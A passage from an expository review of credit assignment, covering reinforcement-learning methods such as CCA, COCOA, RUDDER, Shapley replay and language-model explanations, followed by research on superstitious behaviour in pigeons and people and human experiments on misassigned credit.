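Mesnard and colleagues tested CCA on a game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third if it has the key. Opening the door earns a reward of 1. In the harder version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10, depending on the episode, so all ten are worth 10 or 100. The key's contribution of 1 is hard to detect against that difference. Standard actor-critic learning, which uses an ordinary value estimate as its baseline, took about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. CCA solved the task quickly and consistently, and did better than both versions of HCA. When every apple was worth 1, the actor-critic and CCA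 both learned the task perfectly, while HCA had difficulty. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in HCA's learned probabilities caused this.

In another test, each episode combined up to six tasks in random order, and the agent learned only later whether each choice had been right. CCA mastered all of them in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic had mastered only the tasks with large rewards.

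CCA's weakness showed up in a simpler task, where the agent saw a number and had to choose the same number. Its reward fell with the square of its error, and random noise was added. The noise badly hurt standard learning but barely affected CCA. However, CCA did worse with very little noise than with more. Some information about the action had leaked into the summary, so the agent attributed part of its own success to chance. Weakening the penalty for leaks made performance much worse.

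### Crediting the reward instead of the state

HCA can also give credit to actions that affect the later state but not the reward. Suppose a student tosses a coin to choose striped or plain socks and passes an exam either way, and the state at the moment of passing includes the socks. If the socks are striped, the hindsight probability of having chosen striped is 1, so the coefficient for that choice is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If they are plain, the coefficient for choosing striped is 0/0.5 − 1 = −1. These values cancel out over many exams, but each exam produces a large and meaningless change.

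*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) introduces counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which avoids this problem by starting from the reward, or from a learned description of the rewarding event, instead of the whole state. A pass gives the student no information about the socks, so the hindsight probability is 0.5 and the coefficient is always 0. On tasks designed to test credit over long delays, COCOA's updates had less bias and less random variation than HCA's when compared with exact updates.

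COCOA can still produce highly variable estimates when immediate rewards are noisy. It can also give no credit to an action that matters only in combination with a later one. In the earlier task with two branches, one rewarding skill and the other luck, both branches give a reward half the time as long as the agent chooses its last action at random. The first choice then gets a coefficient of 0, and it starts to matter only once the agent has learned the right last action.

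### Moving a delayed reward to an earlier step

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) changes the rewards instead of the baseline. It trains a network with a memory to predict, at every step, the total reward of the episode. Each step's new reward is the change it makes in that prediction.

In the game with the key, suppose for simplicity that only opening the door gives a reward, of 1. The network might predict a total reward of 0.2 at the start, 0.8 once the agent has the key, and 1 once the door opens. The agent receives 0.6 for picking up the key, nothing for crossing the middle room, and 0.2 for opening the door. These rewards and the starting prediction of 0.2 add up to the original 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same under the old and new rewards, because every episode keeps its total. If the predictions are also accurate, no further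 reward is expected after any action, so the agent can judge each action by its immediate reward alone.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than a method that waits for the outcome. Its lead over TD(λ) grew exponentially with the delay. Adding it to PPO, a standard method for training policies, also raised scores on Atari games, most noticeably in those with delayed rewards.

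One difficulty is that a later state can hide the contribution of an earlier action. If the last screen of a game shows everything the player has achieved, a network can predict the total from that screen and ignore the actions that led to it. Another is that the prediction can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. When Megan first shows her skill, the predicted result jumps, and whatever Alice was doing at that moment gets the reward. Li and colleagues make this criticism of learned sequence models in general, which they think cannot separate an agent's influence from chance.

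### Replaying an episode with different actions

Changing one action at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose an agent picks up two keys, either of which opens the door. If it had skipped just one, it would still have opened the door, so neither key seems to matter. *MemCredit* (2026) describes the same problem in the memory of web-browsing agents, where two stored notes may contain the same essential fact.

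Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, provide a solution by averaging an action's contribution over every order in which one could remove the actions. Removing the brass key first loses nothing, and removing the iron key then loses the whole reward of 1. In the reverse order, removing the brass key second loses the reward. Each key therefore gets a credit of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues apply this to whole episodes. A simulator replays a finished episode with some of the actions replaced by fresh choices from the agent's own policy. The replay has the same random events as the original as long as their states and actions match. The difference in total reward between the two measures what the replaced actions contributed. An episode of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ possible sets of replacements, so the method samples a few and estimates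 the Shapley values from those.

Keeping the random events the same greatly reduces the number of trials needed to measure an action's effect. In one of their examples, a coin toss adds either 0 or 100 to the total, and the agent's action adds 0 or 1. With separate trials, it would take about 20,000 of each action to reduce the typical error to 0.5. Replaying one trial with the same coin toss and the other action gives a difference of exactly 1.

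Li and colleagues compared their method with PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including HCA, CCA, COCOA and RUDDER. The results depended on the task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Two branches, 100 steps, no noise | Several other methods did as well or better |
| Two branches, 100 steps, noisy rewards | The new method succeeded most often |
| A chain of correct actions, with a smaller reward for stopping early | It was the only method to keep working beyond 10 steps |

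HCA failed on the branches because both ended in states that looked the same. On the chain, every run started with one successful episode in memory, so the methods differed in how well they could learn from a known success. All the other methods had collapsed by the time the chain was 15 steps long. The new method also became less reliable on longer chains, because replacing actions at random nearly always broke the sequence. It needed a memory that replayed the most important actions more often, and neither the method nor the memory was enough alone.

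In a separate comparison with only PPO and REINFORCE, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and every reward was noisy. The new method succeeded in all its runs, REINFORCE in about 58% of runs, and PPO in about 5%.

These gains require extra simulation. With one replay per episode, the method uses twice as many steps, which was worthwhile on the tasks with two branches. On the chain it used 16 replays per episode, so although it needed fewer episodes than the other methods, it did not save simulation overall. It also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which a robot or a hospital does not have. Li and colleagues have not yet tested it on standard benchmarks such as Atari.

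Their results also show that credit depends on what the agent would otherwise have done, so the same step can correctly receive different amounts of credit. In a small maze, an agent reached the goal in 13 steps by collecting a key and unlocking a door. When the baseline was an agent that moved at random, nearly every step deserved similar credit. When the baseline was an agent that already knew how to walk toward the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door deserved almost none.

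### Explanations from a language model

A person who watched the game with the key could use background knowledge to guess why the door opened, without needing thousands of episodes. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, try to give a learner this kind of knowledge. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a record of what happened, lists the earlier events that best explain each outcome, and gives each event a weight. They call this an explanatory world model. A simple program then divides the reward among those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat the process for the events themselves, passing reward back to their causes without changing the total.

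In one episode of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the agent received 4 points at the end for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. In the first round of explanations, the points went to those three achievements. In the second, some of the points went back to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made the later achievements possible.

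Corcoll and colleagues compared the method with PPO and with LaRe, which uses a language model to help learn a more detailed reward. When all the points in Crafter came at the end of the episode, PPO did little better than chance. The new method scored about the same as LaRe in episodes of up to 150 steps, and about twice as high in episodes of up to 1,000. In WordCraft, a game about combining items to make new ones, all three methods solved the easier problems, but only the new method solved the harder ones. It did almost as well on those as a version that was given the true recipes.

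The results on recommendation systems are harder to interpret. On recorded data from a video service, the best version predicted users' interest about 2 percentage points better on a standard measure, but LaRe ranked videos better. In a test on a large streaming service, the trained system reproduced 3.75 times as many of the service's recorded recommendations as a system trained only by imitation. That test also used a new reward, based on how many later events the language model linked to a recommendation, so the gain might not come from better credit assignment. The test also didn't measure how listeners would respond to new recommendations.

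The method depends heavily on what the language model already knows. When recommending films, it did better than learning from a separate reward for each film, but it lost this advantage when the researchers hid the films' names. With mostly anonymous videos, it did worse than learning from separate rewards.

### When the model of the cause is wrong

An important objection to all of these methods is that they move the problem instead of solving it. HCA needs accurate hindsight probabilities, CCA needs a summary that separates luck from skill, RUDDER needs good predictions, and the method of Corcoll and colleagues needs a language model that gives correct explanations. If any of these is wrong about the cause, the credit will be wrong too. The final reward alone is not enough to determine which model is right, because many different step-by-step explanations fit the same outcome, as Yu, Sun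 and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpikeCredit*.

The objection is strongest for language models. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gets its hindsight probabilities by telling a language model the outcome, without training it for this purpose. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, warns that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from contribution. Unless researchers check such scores by going back and changing the action, the scores reflect the model's estimate of what would have happened. In one of their prompts, Corcoll and colleagues tell the language model to consider whether the outcome would be less expected without an event, but they do not remove the event to check.

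Some methods do not use a learned model. Li and colleagues use a simulator, and *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) tests for contribution by counting how often events occur. The counts are easy to verify, but according to the paper, this approach is less general than CCA or COCOA.

The harm a wrong model does also depends on how the learner uses it. If a learner with RUDDER's rewards judges an action by the sum of all rewards from that point on, that sum equals the episode's total minus the prediction made just before the action. That prediction could not have depended on the action, so it works like an ordinary baseline, and even a bad one causes no error on average. If the learner uses only the immediate reward, the model's mistakes can make its judgment of the action wrong even on average.

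Explanations written after the episode don't have it either, even though they preserve the total. If a language model assigns the whole reward to picking up the key, no reward comes at or after opening the door, so a learner that counts only later rewards would get no reinforcement for opening it.

Defenders of these methods can reply that a model of causes can be tested. If it predicts that the door would have stayed shut without the key, someone can return the agent to the same position, make it leave the key behind, and see whether the door stays shut. The value of a lit lamp cannot be tested this way because it contains no prediction about what the switch would do.

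Corcoll and colleagues provide the clearest example of acting on a model, using a simulated video service. The simulated users left when videos became too repetitive, and a language model was used to infer the rule for when they left. Its answer was that a new video should not share a tag with any of the previous five. A system that followed this rule earned an average total reward of 6.7 per session, compared with 3.8 without it. Extending the rule to the whole session raised the total to 13.2, and the true rule gave 15.7. The language model's rule was therefore partly right, but it covered too few previous videos. The experiment tested the rule as a restriction on what the system could recommend, so it did not show whether the same knowledge would improve credit assignment.

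The other experiments partly support the reply. Replaying episodes with different actions works well when a simulator can provide the true result, and the language model's explanations in WordCraft were nearly as useful as the true recipes. But CCA's mistakes in the number-matching task came from its own summary, and CCA had no procedure for checking it against the effect of changing an action. No learner in these experiments found an error in its model of causes by intervening and then corrected it.

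## Superstition in pigeons and people

Animals and people can rarely replay an episode with one action changed, so they have few chances to find out that an action made no difference. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported that pigeons developed rituals when food arrived at regular intervals regardless of what they did. He called this a sort of superstition, and the birds seem to have made the same mistake as the agent that kept turning in circles for food it would have received anyway. Other researchers later watched pigeons more closely in the same situation and came to doubt that explanation.

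### Eight birds and a clock

*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes an experiment in which Skinner kept eight pigeons hungry, at 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock moved a food hopper within reach and held it there for five seconds.

Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. The other two birds did nothing clear enough to count. Skinner had not seen any of these habits to a noticeable degree before the regular feeding began.

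Skinner followed one bird for much longer, feeding it once a minute. Its ritual started as a sharp movement of the head to the left and grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. The bird would wait 10 to 20 seconds after eating, then hop rapidly until the food came. When Skinner turned off the feeder, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hopping returned when the feeding resumed. Skinner then stopped the food until the hopping had died out again. When he turned the feeder back on, the bird walked around the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

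Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to bowlers who keep twisting their arms after releasing the ball.

### How a coincidence could feed itself

Skinner explained the birds' habits by assuming that food strengthens whatever behaviour it closely follows, whether or not the behaviour produced it. A bird is always doing something when the food arrives, so it then does that thing more often. This makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding, which strengthens the habit again.

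For example, suppose a pigeon spends a tenth of its time turning. The chance that it is turning during at least one of the next four feedings is about 34%. If one coincidence raises the time it spends turning to three tenths, the chance becomes about 76%. The pigeon gets the same amount of food, but more of it arrives while the pigeon is turning.

The argument also works only if the habit survives the repetitions that bring no food. Skinner's birds typically repeated their rituals five or six times between feedings, and he thought each unrewarded repetition weakened the habit a little, so the next feeding had to come soon. An interval of 15 seconds worked very well and a minute much less well, although he could stretch the interval to two minutes once a ritual was established.

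Skinner assumed that only order and closeness in time matter. The TD rule rests on much the same assumption, but a TD learner would not need such frequent feeding. Suppose its state includes the time since the last meal. If it turns five seconds after eating and no food comes, it is still closer to the next meal, and the state it has reached has a value of its own. The TD error is then about zero, so the value of turning does not fall. But standing still would bring the next meal just as close, so the ritual would last only if the learner rarely tried anything else.

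### What pigeons do while they wait

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what pigeons were doing at each second between feedings. Four birds received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Their behaviour settled into two phases. Soon after eating, they engaged in activities that varied from bird to bird, such as turning, flapping their wings or moving along the wall. Later in the interval, each bird switched to one activity and usually kept it up until the food came. In every case but one, this was pecking at the wall around the food opening.

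How the pecking developed is hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening. They were most often doing this when food arrived, so by Skinner's explanation it should have become stronger. Instead it suddenly disappeared and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had not pecked in any earlier session.

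Staddon and Simmelhag thought a different kind of learning explained most of this. Food makes pigeons peck, and the birds could tell from the time since their last meal when food was due, so they began to peck in advance, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds would get no food for several more. Two of the birds pecked less at about that point, which supports this explanation.

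In an experiment by Williams and Williams (1969), a key lit up shortly before food arrived. Pigeons pecked the lit key even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. A bird that had learned from the results of its pecking should have stopped.

Staddon and Simmelhag did not claim to have explained every case. One of their birds kept its head in the food opening for many sessions before it started pecking, and other laboratories had seen birds keep up different habits for long periods.

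In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) also fed pigeons every 15 seconds but found no pecking at the wall. Their first four birds often circled away after eating, then returned to the wall that held the hopper, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. This behaviour appeared within the first two days and was almost identical in all four birds. Skinner's explanation predicts that different birds will pick up different habits, because each experiences different coincidences.

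They then tested that explanation more directly:

| What Timberlake and Lucas did | What the pigeons did |
|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn for food, then fed them by the clock | The trained behaviour faded and the usual behaviour at the wall replaced it |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then started it again | The birds went back to the same behaviour |
| Gave food sooner, or immediately, when a bird stayed near the hopper | Time at the wall did not increase consistently |
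| Withheld food when a bird went near the hopper | All four birds still developed the behaviour at first, and one kept it up |

The first result is especially damaging, because the trained birds began with a habit that food had already followed many times. The second contradicts what Skinner saw in his one hopping bird. In a later experiment, Timberlake and Lucas put the food hopper in the middle of the floor of a large cage, and the birds circled around it as pigeons do when they look for seeds on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding triggers parts of a pigeon's natural foraging behavior, and that the surroundings affect which parts appear.

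Other species fit this pattern. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes an experiment in which ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons, while chickens spent nearly all their time scratching and pecking at the floor, as wild chickens do to find food.

### What survives of Skinner's account

If Timberlake and Lucas are right, much of the pigeons' behaviour is not misassigned credit. Time since the last meal does predict the next one, so the birds may have learned a real pattern and reacted to it as pigeons naturally do. In this explanation, they need not value the ritual as a way to get food.

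Skinner stood by his observation. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he says he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and describes the rituals as "of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody could predict their form. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, objects that some studies presented as repetitions of Skinner's may not be, because they concentrate on behaviour after it has settled. This is a fair objection to Staddon and Simmelhag, whose birds' behaviour changed over many sessions, but it is less convincing against Timberlake and Lucas, who saw the shared behaviour almost immediately.

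Accidental rewards do have some effect. The birds that Timberlake and Lucas had trained to turn still moved around more than those they had trained to peck. Several experiments have found that an animal that has earned food only three times may keep responding when the food no longer depends on what it does. But in most of the studies that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, pigeons pecked a key less and less once food came whether or not they pecked, sometimes almost stopping.

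The same review covers therapists who give attention, food or breaks on a timer to reduce harmful behaviour. If accidental rewards were powerful, this treatment should often strengthen the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Therapists have worried about this for decades, but it seems to be rare and easy to reverse.

Skinner's mechanism is therefore possible, and may well start a habit or keep one going for a while, but the evidence does not support it as the main cause of the pigeons' rituals.

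### Levers, marbles and a joystick

People do not share pigeons' ways of looking for food, so a person's ritual is easier to attribute to coincidence. Koichi Ono (1987) put 20 students one at a time in a room with three levers and a counter that gave points at regular or irregular intervals, averaging 30 or 60 seconds. Nothing the students did affected the points. Only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour. One of them stopped using the levers, began touching things around the room, and ended up jumping to reach the ceiling with a slipper.

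Children seem to develop rituals more often. In *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children*, a 1980 conference paper that they developed into a 1987 article, Wagner and Morris had a mechanical clown give marbles to 12 preschoolers every 15 or 30 seconds. The children could later trade the marbles for toys. Between a third and a half of them developed superstitious behaviour, such as touching the clown or making faces at it. Four others had favourite behaviours that the researchers could not clearly call superstitious, and three did little of anything in particular. The length of the interval made no difference. With so few children, the true proportion could be much higher or lower.

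Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that an increase in a behaviour during such experiments does not prove that the rewards strengthened it. A bored child, for example, may make faces at a clown even without rewards. People can also invent a rule after one or two coincidences and then follow it, which differs from a habit that rewards have gradually strengthened.

Thirkettle, Walton and colleagues (2013), in *No learning where to go without first knowing where you're coming from*, tested the comparison with TD learning using simple movements that required little in the way of a rule. They note that an eligibility trace would produce something like Skinner's superstition, because it credits the useless parts of a successful movement along with the useful ones. Thirty students moved a joystick, with no guidance on the screen, until they found a hidden spot that covered 0.28% of the area. A beep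 signalled success after a delay of up to 0.45 seconds, during which their hands kept moving. They then had to find the same spot nine more times from the same starting point.

The students got better with practice and dropped much of the unnecessary movement. In a second experiment, 15 students had to start from a different place each time, and they learned little or nothing. This suggests that people store the movement that worked rather than the location of the target, as might a learner that credits recent actions. But the students improved at about the same rate whatever the delay, and only the longest delay made their paths less direct. If useless movements during the delay had also been credited, longer delays should have slowed improvement.

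### The illusion of control

The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence a chance outcome. In *Illusory Contingency in Children at the State Fair* (Weisz, 1981), most of the children aged 6 to 10 who had just played games of chance thought the results were controllable. Adults make the same mistake in the laboratory, usually in a task where they choose whether to press a button and then see whether a light comes on.

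The amount of control a button gives is the difference between two probabilities:

control = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not anyone presses, pressing gives 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 control, and the same is true if it comes on 25% of the time either way. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) found that students who were not depressed still thought they had more control when the light came on often. Depressed students seemed more accurate, but a preregistered study by Dev and colleagues (2022) found no link between depressive symptoms and the illusion.

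People feel more in control of an unpleasant outcome when it is rare. In an experiment that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe, some students tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen. It appeared every six seconds or every six minutes, whatever they did, and the students who saw it every six minutes reported more control. They may have taken credit for the time when it did not appear.

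The linear TD rule predicts part of this pattern. Suppose the learner has two concepts, "I pressed" and "I am doing this task". The second is active on every trial. Both weights start at 0, and a light that comes on counts as a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average weight of pressing would be:

| How often the light comes on | Presses on every trial: final weight | Presses on half of trials: highest average weight | Presses on half of trials: final weight |
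|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.21, after about 16 trials | 0 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.07, after about 16 trials | 0 |

A learner that always presses permanently splits the credit between the two concepts, as with the socks and the preparation. A learner that sometimes doesn't press makes the same mistake at first, but the trials without a press gradually transfer the value to the task itself. In both cases, the mistake is larger when the light comes on more often.

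In an experiment by Helena Matute (1996), students heard unpleasant noises that stopped regardless of what they did. Students told to try to stop the noises responded at almost every opportunity and came to believe they had control. Those told to find out how much control was possible held back on some trials and judged the situation accurately.

The rule also predicts that people who sometimes refrain from acting should lose the illusion with practice. Fernando Blanco, Matute and Miguel Vadillo (2011) tested this in two experiments and found that the illusion persisted. People who acted more often reported more control, and their ratings were better predicted by how often they acted than by the relationship they saw between their actions and the outcomes. The simple TD account therefore explains the start of such an illusion better than its persistence.

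When people do have control, they are often good at judging how much. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe) describes an experiment in which students tapped a telegraph key that produced an outcome with different probabilities. The students' ratings roughly followed the true probabilities. Some people seem more prone to mistakes than others. *Superstition predicts perception of illusory control* (Griffiths, Shehabi and colleagues) used a task with a button and a light. *An altered perception of illusory control* (Dolan, 2018) reports that more superstitious people were more likely to see a causal relationship that was not there.

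### When false alarms are worth the cost

A learner can have a good reason to act as if it caused something even when it knows that it probably did not. Peter Killeen (1978) taught pigeons to report whether a light had just gone off because they pecked it or because a computer turned it off. They answered by choosing one of two keys and were right 80–90% of the time. When one answer earned more reward than the other, the birds chose it more often. Killeen concluded that superstition could come from such a bias rather than from an inability to detect causes.

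Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pigeons and confirmed that the birds could tell the difference. They were most accurate when the event was a light going off, less accurate when the cage went dark, and least accurate when the event was food. Extra training did not remove these gaps in accuracy. The lower accuracy with food weakens the case against Skinner a little, because his birds received food.

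Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier (2007) make a similar argument about evolution in *Superstition and Belief as Inevitable By-products of an Adaptive Learning Strategy*. An animal that learns from coincidences becomes superstitious if it accepts too little evidence and misses real causes if it demands too much. The best standard of evidence depends on how harmful each mistake is and on what the animal already knows, but no standard avoids both mistakes. ASU News reports in *'Very superstitious'* that Killeen has since named a lack of data and prior beliefs as possible reasons for superstition.

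Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko (2009) put the trade-off into an inequality in *The Evolution of Superstitious and Superstition-like Behaviour*. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, and the chance that a predator made it is p. Running away costs c, and if there is a predator, it gains the animal b. Natural selection favours running if

pb > c

With b = 100 and c = 1, an animal should run whenever p is above 0.01. If p is 0.02, running gains it 2 on average and loses it 1, even though there is no predator 49 times out of 50. At p = 0.9, running would rarely be a mistake, and at p = 0.005, the animal should not run at all. False alarms are therefore most common when the real connection is weak but still strong enough to be worth acting on.

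An animal that runs for this reason has not necessarily misassigned credit. If its 2% estimate is correct, it values running correctly, though it looks superstitious to someone who sees it run from the wind 49 times.

Foster and Kokko extend the model to animals that cannot estimate a separate probability for every pair of events. Suppose rustling grass means a predator 4% of the time, rustling trees never do, the two are equally common, and the animal treats them as the same sound. The average probability is 2%, so it should run from both. Here the animal does credit rustling trees with signaling a predator, because it has one concept for both sounds. The mistake is still worth making if telling the sounds apart would be a greater burden than the unnecessary running.

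These models explain why superstition might survive natural selection, but they do not show that any particular superstition arose this way. Applied to Skinner's pigeons, the argument would be that searching for food takes little effort and often succeeds in the wild, so natural selection may favor a tendency to search even if pigeons then also search in a cage where it is useless. This argument fits Timberlake and Lucas's explanation at least as well as Skinner's.

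### Superstitions that people teach each other

Few people who avoid black cats do so because they have often had bad luck after meeting one. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* describes superstitions as primarily beliefs, which often depend on a person's culture and need not affect what the person does at any given moment. This limits the comparison with TD learning, in which value comes from rewards the learner has experienced.

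Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, compared people who worked alone with people who first watched someone else. Participants could click a coloured rectangle on a screen. They received points while it was one colour and none while it was another, but the clicks had no effect. Ten people did the task alone for three sessions. Eight of them clicked less over time. The median rating of their own control, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 5 after the first session to 0 after the second.

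Other participants formed chains, in which each person watched the previous one and then took over. The first person in every chain was an actor who clicked only when the colour associated with points was showing. In the two chains where the colours kept their meanings, 11 of the 12 participants did the same. They also reported more control than people did after a first session working alone. When the colours changed meaning with every new person, participants clicked during both colours, and their ratings of control did not differ reliably from those of people working alone.

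Each person in a chain did only one session, so a newcomer could copy the habit before experience had much chance to weaken it. A useless ritual can survive this way in a group even if every member would eventually give it up alone. There were only four chains, and the sessions differed in length, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Rewards can still play a part in superstitions that people learn from others. A child who touches wood because it pleases a grandparent has correctly learned what causes that reward. But once the child believes that touching wood prevents accidents, each day without an accident may seem to confirm it, much as long periods without the word "bad" seem to have convinced the students.

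People's stated beliefs about a superstition can also differ from what they have learned to value. Someone may sincerely say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck but feel no alarm when one breaks. People can also give credit to features they know are irrelevant, so someone who dismisses the idea of lucky socks may still be uncomfortable without them. In an earlier experiment with 40 students, Benvenuti and colleagues did find that those who responded more tended to report more control. But a rating of control measures a belief, while the TD rule predicts choices and expectations of reward.

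### Influenza, a bridge and attraction

In *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett recalls mistaking symptoms of influenza for attraction. She was on a coffee date with a man who did not especially attract her when her face flushed and her stomach fluttered, and she decided that she must be attracted to him after all. She agreed to see him again, then went home and was sick.

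Steven Byrnes once used this story as an example of credit assignment working strangely, but he withdrew the example in January 2026. He now thinks that an innate drive was triggered for a strange reason and that credit assignment in Barrett's brain worked exactly as expected.

Whether he is right depends on what counts as the reward. If the reward was the fluttering itself, the illness caused it, not the man. Any value that Barrett's brain then gave the man was misassigned, even though the learning rule worked normally. Byrnes's new description suggests that the reward was a feeling of attraction, which innate circuits produced partly in response to the symptoms. Barrett would probably not have felt attracted to anyone if she had been flushed and queasy alone at home. In that case the man was one of the causes, and the mistake was in the reward signal, which the illness made stronger than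 it should have been.

Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron (1974) studied a similar confusion in *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction under Conditions of High Anxiety*. A woman interviewed men on a high, swaying suspension bridge near Vancouver or on a low, solid bridge nearby, and offered them her phone number. Of the men who took it, 9 of 18 from the high bridge later called her, compared with 2 of 16 from the low one. Dutton and Aron suggested that the men on the high bridge had mistaken some of their fear for attraction.

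A few calls either way would have changed this result. Men who choose to cross a frightening bridge may also be bolder about phoning strangers, so Dutton and Aron tried to control for this by comparing men on the high bridge with men who had crossed it and had time to calm down. The men on the bridge were again more likely to call.

Later research supports a link between arousal and attraction better than it supports this explanation. Gregory White and colleagues (1981) had men run on the spot before watching a video of a woman. Compared with men who had hardly exercised, they found her more attractive when she was made up to look attractive, and less attractive when she was made up to look unattractive. Arousal seems to have strengthened their existing reaction. A meta-analysis by Craig Foster and colleagues (1998) found that arousal increases attraction even when its source is obvious,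 so the effect does not require people to be mistaken about why their hearts are racing.

These findings fit Byrnes's new description fairly well, because they suggest that the other person helps cause the feeling and arousal makes it stronger. They are weaker evidence about learning, since most such experiments measure attraction while the person is still aroused. A learned value should last until the next day, when the heart rate is back to normal or the influenza has gone. The phone calls in Dutton and Aron's bridge study came closer to testing this, because the men made them after leaving the bridge.

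## How human and animal brains assign credit

Most people who developed superstitions in the laboratory did not know that their actions had no effect, so false beliefs could explain much of their behavior. If misassigned credit came only from false beliefs, people who knew what caused a reward would not credit anything else. Researchers can test this by telling people the cause in advance.

### Credit for something people know is irrelevant

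Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, did so with an online game. In each round, players saw two coloured leaves, one on the left and one on the right, and pressed a key to pick one. They got either a gold coin, worth real money, or a black coin, worth nothing. Each of the four leaf colours had its own chance of giving a gold coin, and these chances drifted slowly. The computer placed the leaves at random, so the side did not affect the reward.

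About half of the 504 players in the first experiment heard a story that explained this. In the story, a wizard was buying leaves for a potion and cared only about their colour, and the wind blew each leaf to a random side. The other players received the same rules without the story. Before starting, everyone had to answer all ten questions on a quiz correctly, including one about the random placement.

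The researchers then looked at rounds in which neither colour from the previous round was on offer. The last result was no help in choosing between the two new leaves, but it still affected which side people picked:

| Instructions | Picked the same side after a gold coin | Picked the same side after a black coin |
|---|---|---|
| With the story | 47% | 44% |
| Without the story | 48% | 43% |

All four figures are below 50% because people tended to switch sides whatever happened. They switched a little less often when a side had just given a reward.

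To measure the mistake, Ben-Artzi and colleagues fitted a model in which colours and sides each have a learned value:

value of a leaf = λ × value of its colour + (1 − λ) × value of its side

This λ is a weight and is unrelated to the λ of eligibility traces. A player who ignored the sides would have a λ of 1. The estimates were 0.94 with the story and 0.87 without it, but the evidence that the two groups differed was weak.

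Suppose an orange leaf on the left has a colour value of 0.55 and a blue leaf on the right has one of 0.5. The right side has brought more reward lately, so the left side has a value of 0.3 and the right side 0.7. With λ = 0.94, the orange leaf still looks better, at 0.535 against 0.512. With λ = 0.87, the blue leaf looks better, at 0.526 against 0.518. The sides therefore matter mainly when the colours are close in value, so little reward is lost. Still, players with a lower λ chose the better colour less often and earned less.

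Practice did not help in a second experiment, in which 158 people played 200 rounds a day for three days. λ was 0.89, 0.88 and 0.83 on successive days, and the last coin affected the choice of side more on the third day than on the first.

People also mistakenly gave credit to colours. In another version, with 195 players, the reward depended on which of four places a player chose, and the colours only marked which two places were available. Players picked the same colour again 61% of the time after a reward and 47% of the time after no reward, and λ was only 0.59. These players had to look at the colours to choose, whereas people in an earlier experiment by Rmus and colleagues could ignore the colours, which did not interfere with their learning. Ben-Artzi and colleagues suggest that people assign credit to every feature they use in making a choice, whether or not it predicts the reward.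 This is close to Byrnes's idea that credit goes to whatever is active in the world model.

The effect remained in two further experiments that hid the chosen side or colour when the coin appeared. This counts against the explanation that people linked the coin with a side simply because the chosen leaf was still on the screen. Simulated players who ignored the sides and chose at random in a third of rounds did not show the effect, so inattention does not explain it. Ben-Artzi and colleagues could not rule out that some players misunderstood the game despite the quiz. People might also track irrelevant features in case the rules change, or because ignoring them takes more effort than the extra coins are worth.

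People who were better at remembering coloured squares in a separate test of working memory gave less credit to the irrelevant feature. The correlation with λ was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Keeping the rules in mind may help people ignore the sides, but general intelligence could also explain the link.

Knowing the cause therefore seems to limit misassigned credit but not prevent it. The quiz required the players to understand that colour was the cause. They gave colour most of the credit, but they also gave a little to something they knew was irrelevant.

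### Several kinds of learning in one brain

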